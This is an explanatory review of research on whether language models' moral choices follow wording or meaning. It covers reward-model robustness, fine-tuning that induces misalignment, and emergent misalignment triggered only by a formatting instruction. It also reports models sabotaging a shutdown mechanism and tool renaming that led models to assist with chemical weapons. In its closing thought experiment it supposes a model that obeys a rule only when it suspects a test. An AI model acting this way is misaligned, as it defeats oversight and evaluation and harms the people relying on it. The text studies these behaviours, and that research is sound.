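The last two models have the same average and differ only in the separate columns. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) describes this problem. It also refers to a 2023 study by Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, in which randomizing the order of the options made models' survey answers much more evenly balanced. Many apparent differences in opinion between models had come from their position biases.

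### Preferences estimated from many choices

Averaging can also reveal a preference that labels do not explain. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. They used both orders, combined the answers and estimated a utility for each outcome, which is a number for how strongly the model favours it. Each utility has an average μ and a variance σ². The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

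P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x's average is 1 higher than y's and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

A model's choices can be ranked only if they are consistent. A model that prefers x to y, y to z and z to x has a preference cycle, which rules out a ranking. If a model chose at random between the options in every pair, a quarter of all triples would form a cycle. In the largest models, fewer than 1% did. A habit of answering "A" can't explain this. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and combined the results, so the habit would put every pair at 50%, but the larger models had clear preferences.

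These preferences also remained coherent when Mazeika and colleagues changed the option labels, phrasing and capitalisation and translated the questions into seven languages. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) similarly reports that swapping options A and B left three models' estimated preferences much the same, though some order bias remained. Some smaller models had too much order bias for the researchers to estimate their preferences.

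Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge in language models as they grow. Their results are good evidence that large models' choices depend on what the outcomes mean, but weaker evidence that a model has one fixed set of values, because none of the changes altered the situation.

### The same choice in a different task

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models make similar choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The study covers more than 1.2 million choices.

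In one experiment, language models judged which of two countries had, for example, the more interesting culture or the higher life expectancy. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task produced a statistically significant difference in 37% of comparisons. Paraphrasing did so in 10%, and changing the randomness of the model's word choice did so in 5%. Chance alone would produce about 5%, so the task clearly mattered, but paraphrasing had little or no detectable effect.

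A second experiment estimated utilities for 50 outcomes, including deaths prevented, sums of money and changes to AI systems. The overall rankings barely changed between tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96, but 61% of the outcomes moved significantly between at least two tasks. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It never did so when it had no task or was writing a news article or Reddit post.

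Trhlik and colleagues also calculated exchange rates, such as how much money a model would treat as equal to one life. For the typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. This probably overstates the effect, because random error alone would create some gap between the highest and lowest of five estimates. Two settings differed by a smaller factor, 1.55 on average.

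A school essay and a Reddit post have different readers and purposes, so a changed answer isn't a failure of invariance. The model may be writing what it expects such a text to contain. Trhlik and colleagues did not distinguish this explanation from a change in the model's own preferences. Either way, values measured without a task poorly predict the finer choices a model makes during a task.

### Reward models

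Wording can also affect which values a model learns. Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second model that reads a request and an answer and scores the answer. The language model learns to produce answers that score highly. If the reward model gives higher scores to answers with a certain phrase or format, the language model can learn to use it without giving better answers.

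Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, tested ten leading reward models on pairs of answers, one good and one bad. They made 28 kinds of change that should leave the better answer better. These include:

- paraphrasing the request and both answers
- adding typing errors or quotation marks
- renaming the variables in programs and removing unnecessary spaces
- adding the comment "bad" to each line of a correct program and "good" to each line of a wrong one

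The clearest example of a surface cue comes from maths. In the original test, every correct solution had its final answer in a box, and every wrong one had it under a heading. When the researchers swapped the two formats, reward model accuracy fell from over 95% to 73% in one case. The format had a large effect, but the content mattered more, since a reward model that relied on format alone would have scored 0% after the swap.

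Some of the changes alter more than the wording. A comment that calls a correct line "bad" adds false information, and deleting a random word can change what a sentence means. Paraphrases are a fairer test, though a language model wrote them and the researchers checked only a few. A reward model that they trained in the usual way lost 5 to 12 points on paraphrases, depending on the type of question. That is about a tenth to a third of its advantage over guessing, so it kept most of its ability to rank the answers.

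### Teaching equal scores for paraphrases

Wu and colleagues then trained another reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores. If s is the correct score, r the model's score for the answer and r′ its score for the paraphrase, training reduces

(r − s)² + 10(r − r′)².

Suppose that the correct score is 4. If the model gives the answer 3.5 and the paraphrase 2.5, the total is 0.25 + 10, or 10.25. If it gives both a 3, the total is only 1, even though its score for the original answer is now further from 4. The method can therefore trade some accuracy for consistency, as the results also suggest:

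| Type of question | Usual training, original → changed | Equal scores, original → changed |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Maths and programming | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

The drop shrank for every type of question. On difficult chat questions, it roughly halved, from 16.6 points to 8.7, but just over half of that improvement came from a lower score on the original questions. On safety questions, the new model did worse on both versions. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because the training data contained no examples specifically about safety. They also argue that the original scores are a poor measure of quality, since a model can raise them by using cues such as the boxed answers.

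On some questions, training on paraphrases helped more with other changes than with paraphrases. The loss from paraphrasing fell from 5.0 points to 1.4 on ordinary chat questions, but barely changed on difficult ones and rose slightly in maths and programming.

The new reward model also led to better answers, according to a language model acting as judge. In one test, a language model wrote 64 answers to each request, and the one with the highest reward score was kept. In this test and a related one, the judge preferred the new reward model's results to the usual model's in up to 59% of comparisons. The judge, Llama 3 70B, had also written the training paraphrases, so human judges would provide stronger evidence.

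### Good advice in the wrong setting

Fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) can also teach a habit that depends partly on wording. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained four small open models on advice that was good in its original setting. In one training example, the advice is to keep a wildlife survey's unfiltered recordings, because researchers may later find faint animal calls in them.

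The researchers then asked about a smart-home service that records background sounds. Before the training, Llama 3 8B recommended asking residents for consent. Afterward, it recommended keeping the raw recordings because they could reveal when people were home.

They ran the experiment in three areas, with 1,000 training examples and 1,000 test questions in each. Another language model judged how often the answers were unacceptable:

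| Training examples | Test questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping or sharing research data | Personal privacy | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Choosing animals by sex for breeding | Equal treatment of men and women | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Descriptions of dangerous acts, such as animals jumping from cliffs | People's physical safety | 6.3–25.8% | 17.0–31.4% |

The test questions deliberately used wording similar to the training examples. To see how much this mattered, Bakman and colleagues had a language model paraphrase the questions using as few of the original words as possible. In another version, the paraphrases also avoided the 20 words that most increased the chance of the unwanted answers.

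Paraphrasing reduced unwanted answers to the privacy questions in all four models, but the rates stayed well above their levels before training. Removing the 20 words had a similar or slightly larger effect, and keeping them while changing the rest usually brought the rate closer to the original. On equal treatment, paraphrasing reduced unwanted answers a lot in the two Qwen models and less in the two Llama models. On physical safety, it made little consistent difference. Shared words strengthened the habit in some cases but were not its main cause.

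The models seem to have responded to a broader similarity between the questions. The wildlife and smart-home questions are both about whether to keep recordings, so they share part of their meaning. The models missed the difference that mattered, that the smart-home recordings came from people's homes. This is a failure of sensitivity, as when GPT-4o-mini rated shaving an elder as harshly as shaming him.

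Adding examples of the missing distinction worked better than general safety training. Adding 50 good answers about personal privacy to the training data brought the rate of unwanted answers back to about its original level. Adding up to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably reduce it.

### Misbehaviour that depends on a format

Wording had a much larger effect in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (Saxena, 2026). Earlier researchers had found that training a model on one kind of harmful answer, such as bad medical advice, can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Saxena trained three models on bad medical advice and ended every request with an instruction to put the answer between a start tag and an end tag.

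He then asked eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as a world leader, and collected 50 answers to each. These are the shares of harmful answers:

| | Without the tag instruction | With the tag instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.0% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0% | 12.2% |

The questions were the same in both columns, so the instruction about format accounts for nearly all of the difference. A developer who tested these models only with ordinary prompts would have found almost nothing wrong. The separation was weaker in models trained on risky financial advice, which gave harmful answers 6 to 16% of the time without the instruction and 21 to 40% with it. Saxena suggests that financial ideas overlap more with general knowledge, which makes the bad advice harder to confine to one format.

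Saxena also tested whether the models responded to the instruction's exact words or to its meaning. Qwen gave harmful answers 21.8% of the time with the original instruction. The rate fell to 11.2% with a direct rewording and 10.0% with a vaguer one, so the exact wording accounted for about half of the effect.

He attributes the remaining half to meaning, but both rewordings still contained the same two tags, which alone could have triggered the behaviour. A second test has the same problem, because every version of its phrase contained the word "duck". He trained Qwen with an instruction to begin its answer with "it looks like a duck". The rate of harmful answers was 17.5% with that phrase, 23.8% with "it quacks like a duck" and 15.0% with "it's probably a duck".

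Saxena treats the higher rate for "quacks" as evidence that the model had learned a general idea. But the published rates fit a sample of only 80 answers per phrase. If that was the sample size, the difference is 19 harmful answers against 14, which could easily be due to chance. A cleaner test would describe the bird without naming it and also use "duck" with another meaning, such as lowering one's head.

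## What passing or failing shows about whether values follow meaning

Saxena's models gave most of their harmful answers when a request ended with a formatting instruction, and the larger models in the label ladder mostly stopped cooperating consistently when Circle and Square replaced Cooperate and Defect. It is tempting to conclude that these models' values follow wording. Written out in steps, the argument is:

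1. Two versions of a problem differ only in their labels.
2. The model's answers differ more than they do when it answers the same text again or a paraphrase.
3. Nothing except reliance on the labels explains the difference.
4. The answer therefore depends on the labels.
5. Answers like this express the model's values, so its values follow wording.

A pass supports the opposite conclusion in a similar way. The answer stayed the same, a model that relied on labels would have changed it, and so the model's values follow meaning. Both arguments depend on ruling out other explanations:

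| Result | Possible cause | How an experimenter can check |
|---|---|---|
| Fail | The model relies on the labels | Exchange two labels and see whether the choice follows the word |
| Fail | The new names are hard to copy or tell apart | Use short, distinct names |
| Fail | The new version is harder | Give both versions to people who have seen neither |
| Fail | The old names carried necessary information | State that information in both versions |
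| Pass | The model works from the structure | Change one fact and see whether the answer changes correctly |
| Pass | The model recognises the familiar problem | Make the renamed problem differ from it in one rule |
| Pass | The model trained on renamed examples | Use new names and a new kind of problem |
| Pass | The test is too easy | Include a weak model that should fail |

Ong's swapped Prisoner's Dilemma is strong evidence of reliance on labels. It exchanged two familiar names, so confusion about unfamiliar names can't explain the result.

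Low scores on moral tests can also come from demands other than the moral reasoning being tested. RIET Lab tested whether twelve frontier models could apply a moral principle to a situation step by step. Its follow-up experiments suggest that much of the models' poor performance came from the required output format and the task's framing.

A pass can still be meaningful if the model was trained on renamed examples, because training with thousands of random names may have taught it to ignore names. The pass is misleading if the model has only memorised one published set of names, such as the vocabulary of Mystery Blocksworld.

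Step 5 can fail even when the first four steps hold. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* gave nine models a decision to make in each of three invented workplaces. In one, a support agent could recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer. Paraphrasing a whole scenario shifted Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of taking the measured action by as much as 99 percentage points, and eight of the nine models shifted by more than 50 points in at least one scenario. These are each model's largest shifts, but every rate comes from 100 runs, so chance can't explain them.

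The paper says the results fit two explanations. A model may have a stable policy that wording sometimes disturbs, or it may have no policy beyond its responses to particular wordings. Training could make a stable policy less sensitive to wording, but without one, developers can only control where and how they use the model.

Meaning also had a large effect on the same model's choices. Averaged over the paraphrases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade 96% of the time when it cost almost nothing and 2% of the time when it cost half the customer's monthly pension. A model's choices can therefore depend heavily on both wording and meaning, so one failed renaming test doesn't show that meaning has no influence.

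### Why "cruel" is harder to rename than x

The word "cruel" has a meaning of its own, unlike the x in λx.x², which has no meaning apart from its place in the expression. "Cruel" describes an act, roughly as causing suffering without concern for the victim, and also condemns it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* calls such concepts "thick", in contrast to thin ones such as "wrong", which evaluate an act but barely describe it.

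A neutral label removes both parts of the meaning, and a definition may not fully restore them:

| Version | Text | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Leaving the dog outside was cruel. | – |
| Neutral label | Leaving the dog outside was blick. | The description and the condemnation are both gone. |
| Descriptive definition | Leaving the dog outside caused suffering that the owner could have prevented. | The condemnation is no longer explicit, and the sentence also fits an owner who simply forgot. |
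| Definition with a moral word | Leaving the dog outside was bad because it caused suffering that the owner could have prevented. | The condemnation is back, but so is a moral word. |

Philosophers disagree about whether a purely descriptive definition can fully replace a word like "rude". Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that anyone who agrees that an act causes offence by showing a lack of respect must also agree that it is rude. If she is right, the definition could replace "rude" without losing anything. Critics reply that, by the same reasoning, anyone who agrees that an act is an overt sexual display would have to call it lewd and therefore condemn it. But people can accept that description and see nothing wrong with the act.

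John McDowell asked whether an outsider who did not understand a community's values could learn to apply its moral words correctly. If not, no descriptive definition of "cruel" would cover exactly the acts that people call cruel. A model that correctly followed such a definition would sometimes disagree with ordinary usage, and an experimenter might mistake this for a failure.

Some philosophers answer McDowell by including evaluation in the definition. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka, for example, define a courageous act partly as one that accepts harm to oneself for the sake of greater goods. The outsider then has to know which goals count as good. This may be a better account of courage, but it doesn't give an experimenter a version without moral vocabulary.

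A test could also rename all the moral words at once. Jackson and Pettit argue in *Moral Functionalism* that moral terms get their meanings from their roles in "folk morality", the network of ordinary beliefs about right and wrong. On this view, moral words are somewhat like bound variables, so someone could replace "right", "cruel", "fair" and the rest with nonsense words and preserve their meanings, as long as the text also stated the whole network. Such a prompt would be enormous, and a capable model would probably recognise ordinary morality in it.

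Developers may also want a model to rely on the usual meanings of moral words. Anthropic writes in its guidance for its Claude models that undefined ethical terms should generally mean whatever they normally mean in that context. If a prompt replaces "cruel" with "blick" and gives no definition, a model trained this way is missing information it was trained to use, so a worse answer doesn't indicate that its values are shallow.

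Experimenters can avoid much of the problem by describing the facts without moral words, as Kilov and colleagues did with the underfed children in the rescue-cat scenario. They can also make up a rule and define its key term in the prompt, so that the definition is correct by stipulation.

### Noticing, judging and acting

The claim that a model's values follow meaning combines three narrower claims:

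- **Recognition:** the model notices the facts that matter morally.
- **Verdict:** its judgment depends on those facts.
- **Conduct:** it acts on that judgment.

Zhu and Lazar divide moral reasoning into identifying relevant facts, turning them into moral considerations, weighing these against each other and recommending an action. A model can succeed at one of these steps and fail at the next. Zhu and Lazar take models' long lists of considerations as evidence of ability in the first two steps only. A renaming test can show whether such a list stays the same when names change, but not whether the model used the list to reach its recommendation.

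To test an agent's verdict, an experimenter has to change a fact. If the agent recommends an upgrade when it is cheap but stops recommending it when the price threatens the customer's pension, the verdict depends on the price or something closely connected to it. Renaming the customer and the product can then show whether this pattern depends on particular names.

A model's conduct is harder to infer from its answers to questions. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes a 2024 study by Nunes and colleagues that compared the abstract values GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 endorsed with their judgments of specific scenarios. The values explained between 1% and 10% of the variation in the judgments, compared with 17% to 38% for people. Both models are old, and people were not very consistent either. But the judgments were also questionnaire answers, so predicting actions from stated values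 would require a further inference from judgments to actions.

Kilov and colleagues similarly warn that a model's ability to analyse written cases, such as their 1,000 scenarios, doesn't show how it will behave in practice.

Renaming can test conduct if the experimenter measures what an agent does. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* cites a 2025 study by Sehwag and colleagues in which giving tools more harmless-sounding names made models significantly more likely to take dangerous actions, such as helping to make chemical weapons. Relying on a tool's name, like relying on a function's name, is clearly a fault only if the model also has an accurate description of the tool.

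A model could pass at all three stages and still have bad values. A skilled con artist knows what deception is, recognises it under any name and uses that knowledge to deceive people. Renaming tests can show that a model's choices follow the facts, but not that it draws the right conclusions from them.

In the same paper's financial scenario, a customer asks how a company uses personal data, but the company prefers its agent to give only a link to the privacy policy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the details almost every time, while Kimi K2.6 followed the company's preference 85 to 90% of the time. Their competence scores were nearly identical, 0.81 and 0.80, because the scores measured coherence and not which choice was better.

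Claude also continued to give details after the legal team said that the internal documents contained errors and the customer asked to read the policy online. Its preference was too stable in those cases. An experimenter who tested only for invariance would have counted this as a success.

### The facsimile problem

Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance from moral competence in "A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models" (*Nature*, 2026). Moral performance is giving morally appropriate answers, and moral competence is giving them because of the considerations that make them appropriate.

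It is hard to tell whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as the facsimile problem. Training data includes many moral dilemmas and people's discussions of them, so a model could give good answers without working through the dilemma.

UAB Reporter (2026), a university publication, interviewed Joshua May, a co-author of the paper, and summarises the proposed remedy. Researchers should write unfamiliar questions, vary the wording and format, and change both relevant and irrelevant facts. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it protects a surprise party, while it makes no difference whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday. A competent model should take the party into account but not the day.

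This combines the tests for sensitivity and invariance, and it would expose a model that had only memorised the usual verdict on lying. It is less effective against a model that has learned a broader pattern, such as "deception for a pleasant surprise is acceptable", but the broader the pattern, the more it resembles a moral principle. If a model responded correctly to every relevant change and ignored every irrelevant one, the remaining doubt would be about untested cases.

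In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) gave nine models 200 difficult dilemmas. A language model identified the type of argument in each answer, then asked the standard critical questions for that type. For an argument from consequences, for instance, these include how likely the consequences are. Henselmans and colleagues expected a facsimile to fail when someone challenged the individual steps of its argument.

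The models generally defended their answers well. But on at least 20% of the dilemmas, each model whose reasoning the researchers could examine used one type of argument before its verdict and another to justify it afterward. For some models, the researchers had only a summary of the reasoning, which may not match the original.

A good defence is weak evidence that a model is not a facsimile, because training data also contains many objections and replies. The workplace study tested the same nine models, and paraphrases caused the large shifts in their choices. The two studies used different situations, but together they suggest that a model may argue well for a decision that different wording would have changed.

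### Controls and levels of evidence

Researchers can also be too quick to find humanlike motives behind bad behaviour. In the position paper *Position* (June 2026), Gupta, Nutter and colleagues argue that many studies of deception, self-preservation and similar behaviour make claims their experiments can't support. In one study, models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism, which looked like self-preservation. A later investigation traced much of the behaviour to unclear instructions and the models' incentive to finish their task.

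They call for negative controls, cases that look like the behaviour under study but lack its essential feature. They tested probes, which are programs meant to detect deception from a model's internal vectors. The controls were harmless falsehoods, such as sarcasm or an actor rehearsing a deceptive line. The probes often flagged these as deceptive, which suggests that they were responding partly to a dramatic or dishonest-sounding style.

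Fine-tuning experiments need similar controls. Gupta and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on unpopular but harmless opinions about art and style, and 5.9% of its coherent answers to other questions were then scored as misaligned. So some of the harmful answers that Llama 3.1 8B gave in Saxena's experiment might also have appeared after harmless training, though the two experiments used different questions and scoring.

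The position paper also separates three kinds of evidence, which fit renaming tests as follows:

| Evidence | What it can support | Example from a renaming test |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | The model does this at a certain rate in a particular test | An agent breaks a rule more often when the rule has a nonsense name |
| Functional | The behaviour reliably has harmful effects in realistic use | Customers lose money because the agent breaks the renamed rule |
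| Causal | A particular factor produces the behaviour | Changing only the name changes the agent's choice, and controls rule out other explanations |

A study doesn't need to do all of these, or do them in order. A well-controlled renaming test can provide causal evidence about the effect of a name without measuring harm to customers. But it doesn't identify the mechanism inside the model. For that, researchers have to alter the model itself. Arditi and colleagues did this in 2024 when they removed a direction from models' internal activations and found that the models stopped refusing harmful requests.

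One objection is that waiting for strong evidence could delay action against a serious risk. Gupta and colleagues reply that behavioural evidence can already justify monitoring and further investigation, as long as nobody presents it as proof of a motive. This seems right for renaming tests. If an agent ignores a safety rule under a new name, its developer has reason to fix the problem before knowing whether shallow values or trouble remembering the name caused it.

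### One test, four imaginary models

A made-up rule can combine these checks. It also tests whether a model can follow a moral standard that someone else supplies. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) reviews 69 papers on models' ethical abilities and reports that few studies test for this ability.

Suppose that a used-car dealer has a model write and publish adverts under this rule:

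*Never glorp a buyer. An advert glorps a buyer if its first line leaves out a fault that could injure them.*

A second version of the rule replaces "glorp" with "deceive" and keeps the definition. In each case, the dealer gives the model an inspection report and asks it to leave the report out of the advert. The report reads either "The brakes are not safe" or "The brakes are now safe", and there are no other faults, so one letter determines whether the advert would break the rule.

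Four imaginary models take the test:

- **The word-follower** declines whenever the rule contains a familiar moral word.
- **The meaning-follower** applies the definition to the facts.
- **The translator** decides that "glorp" means "deceive" and applies the ordinary idea of deception.
- **The test-detector** understands the definition but obeys the rule only when it suspects a test.

The first four rows below cross the two names with the two reports. The last two rows add cases that separate the remaining models.

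| Case | Correct | Word-follower | Meaning-follower | Translator | Test-detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Deceive", brakes not safe | Decline | Decline | Decline | Decline | Decline |
| "Deceive", brakes now safe | Publish | Decline | Publish | Publish | Publish |
| "Glorp", brakes not safe | Decline | Publish | Decline | Decline | Decline |
| "Glorp", brakes now safe | Publish | Publish | Publish | Publish | Publish |
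| "Glorp", brakes not safe, report in the last line | Decline | Publish | Decline | Publish | Decline |
| "Code 4", brakes not safe, looks like routine work | Decline | Publish | Decline | Decline | Publish |

The basic design exposes only the word-follower. The translator fails when the dealer wants the brake fault reported in the last line, because the advert then breaks the rule without being deceptive in the ordinary sense. The rule requires the fault to appear in the first line, but the advert still tells the buyer about the brakes.

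A real model may follow words in some runs and meaning in others. If it followed words in 30% of runs and meaning in 70%, it would decline in 100%, 30%, 70% and 0% of runs in the first four rows. Changing the name from "deceive" to "glorp" would lower the refusal rate by 30 percentage points with either report, and changing "not" to "now" would lower it by 70 points with either name.

An auxiliary demand would produce a different pattern. A model that follows meaning but loses track of the word "glorp" 30% of the time, and then publishes the advert, would have refusal rates of 100%, 0%, 70% and 0%. Both models do equally badly with "glorp" and unsafe brakes, but only the one that partly follows words refuses to advertise a safe car.

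The test also needs negative controls. One is to remove the rule and ask the model to put the unsafe-brakes report in the last line. If it still declines, it has some other objection to the advert, so its refusal in the fifth row is weak evidence that it followed the definition. Another is to ask for a glorping advert as an example for a course on spotting bad adverts, and state clearly that no buyer will see it. A model that declines this too may be reacting to the subject of unsafe brakes.

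Even a model that gets every row right may not care about buyers. The experimenter could reverse the rule so that every advert must glorp the buyer when the car has a dangerous fault. A model that applies any rule it receives would then hide the unsafe brakes while still interpreting "glorp" correctly. An objection would show that something besides the stated rule affected the model's choice.

The test-detector is the hardest to identify. A nonsense word makes a test easy to recognise, so the last case uses "code 4", a name that a real company might use. But that case also changes the setting, so an experimenter would need to use "code 4" in an obvious test as well to separate the two effects. Even then, a difference between the two settings would not prove that the model had noticed the test. Gupta and colleagues treat such explanations as hypotheses that need their own evidence. Extra text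 in the routine version might have distracted the model instead.

If the test-detector also recognised the routine-looking case as a test, it would match the meaning-follower in every row. Changing more names would not distinguish the two, so researchers would need evidence from inside the model or from its behaviour in real use.
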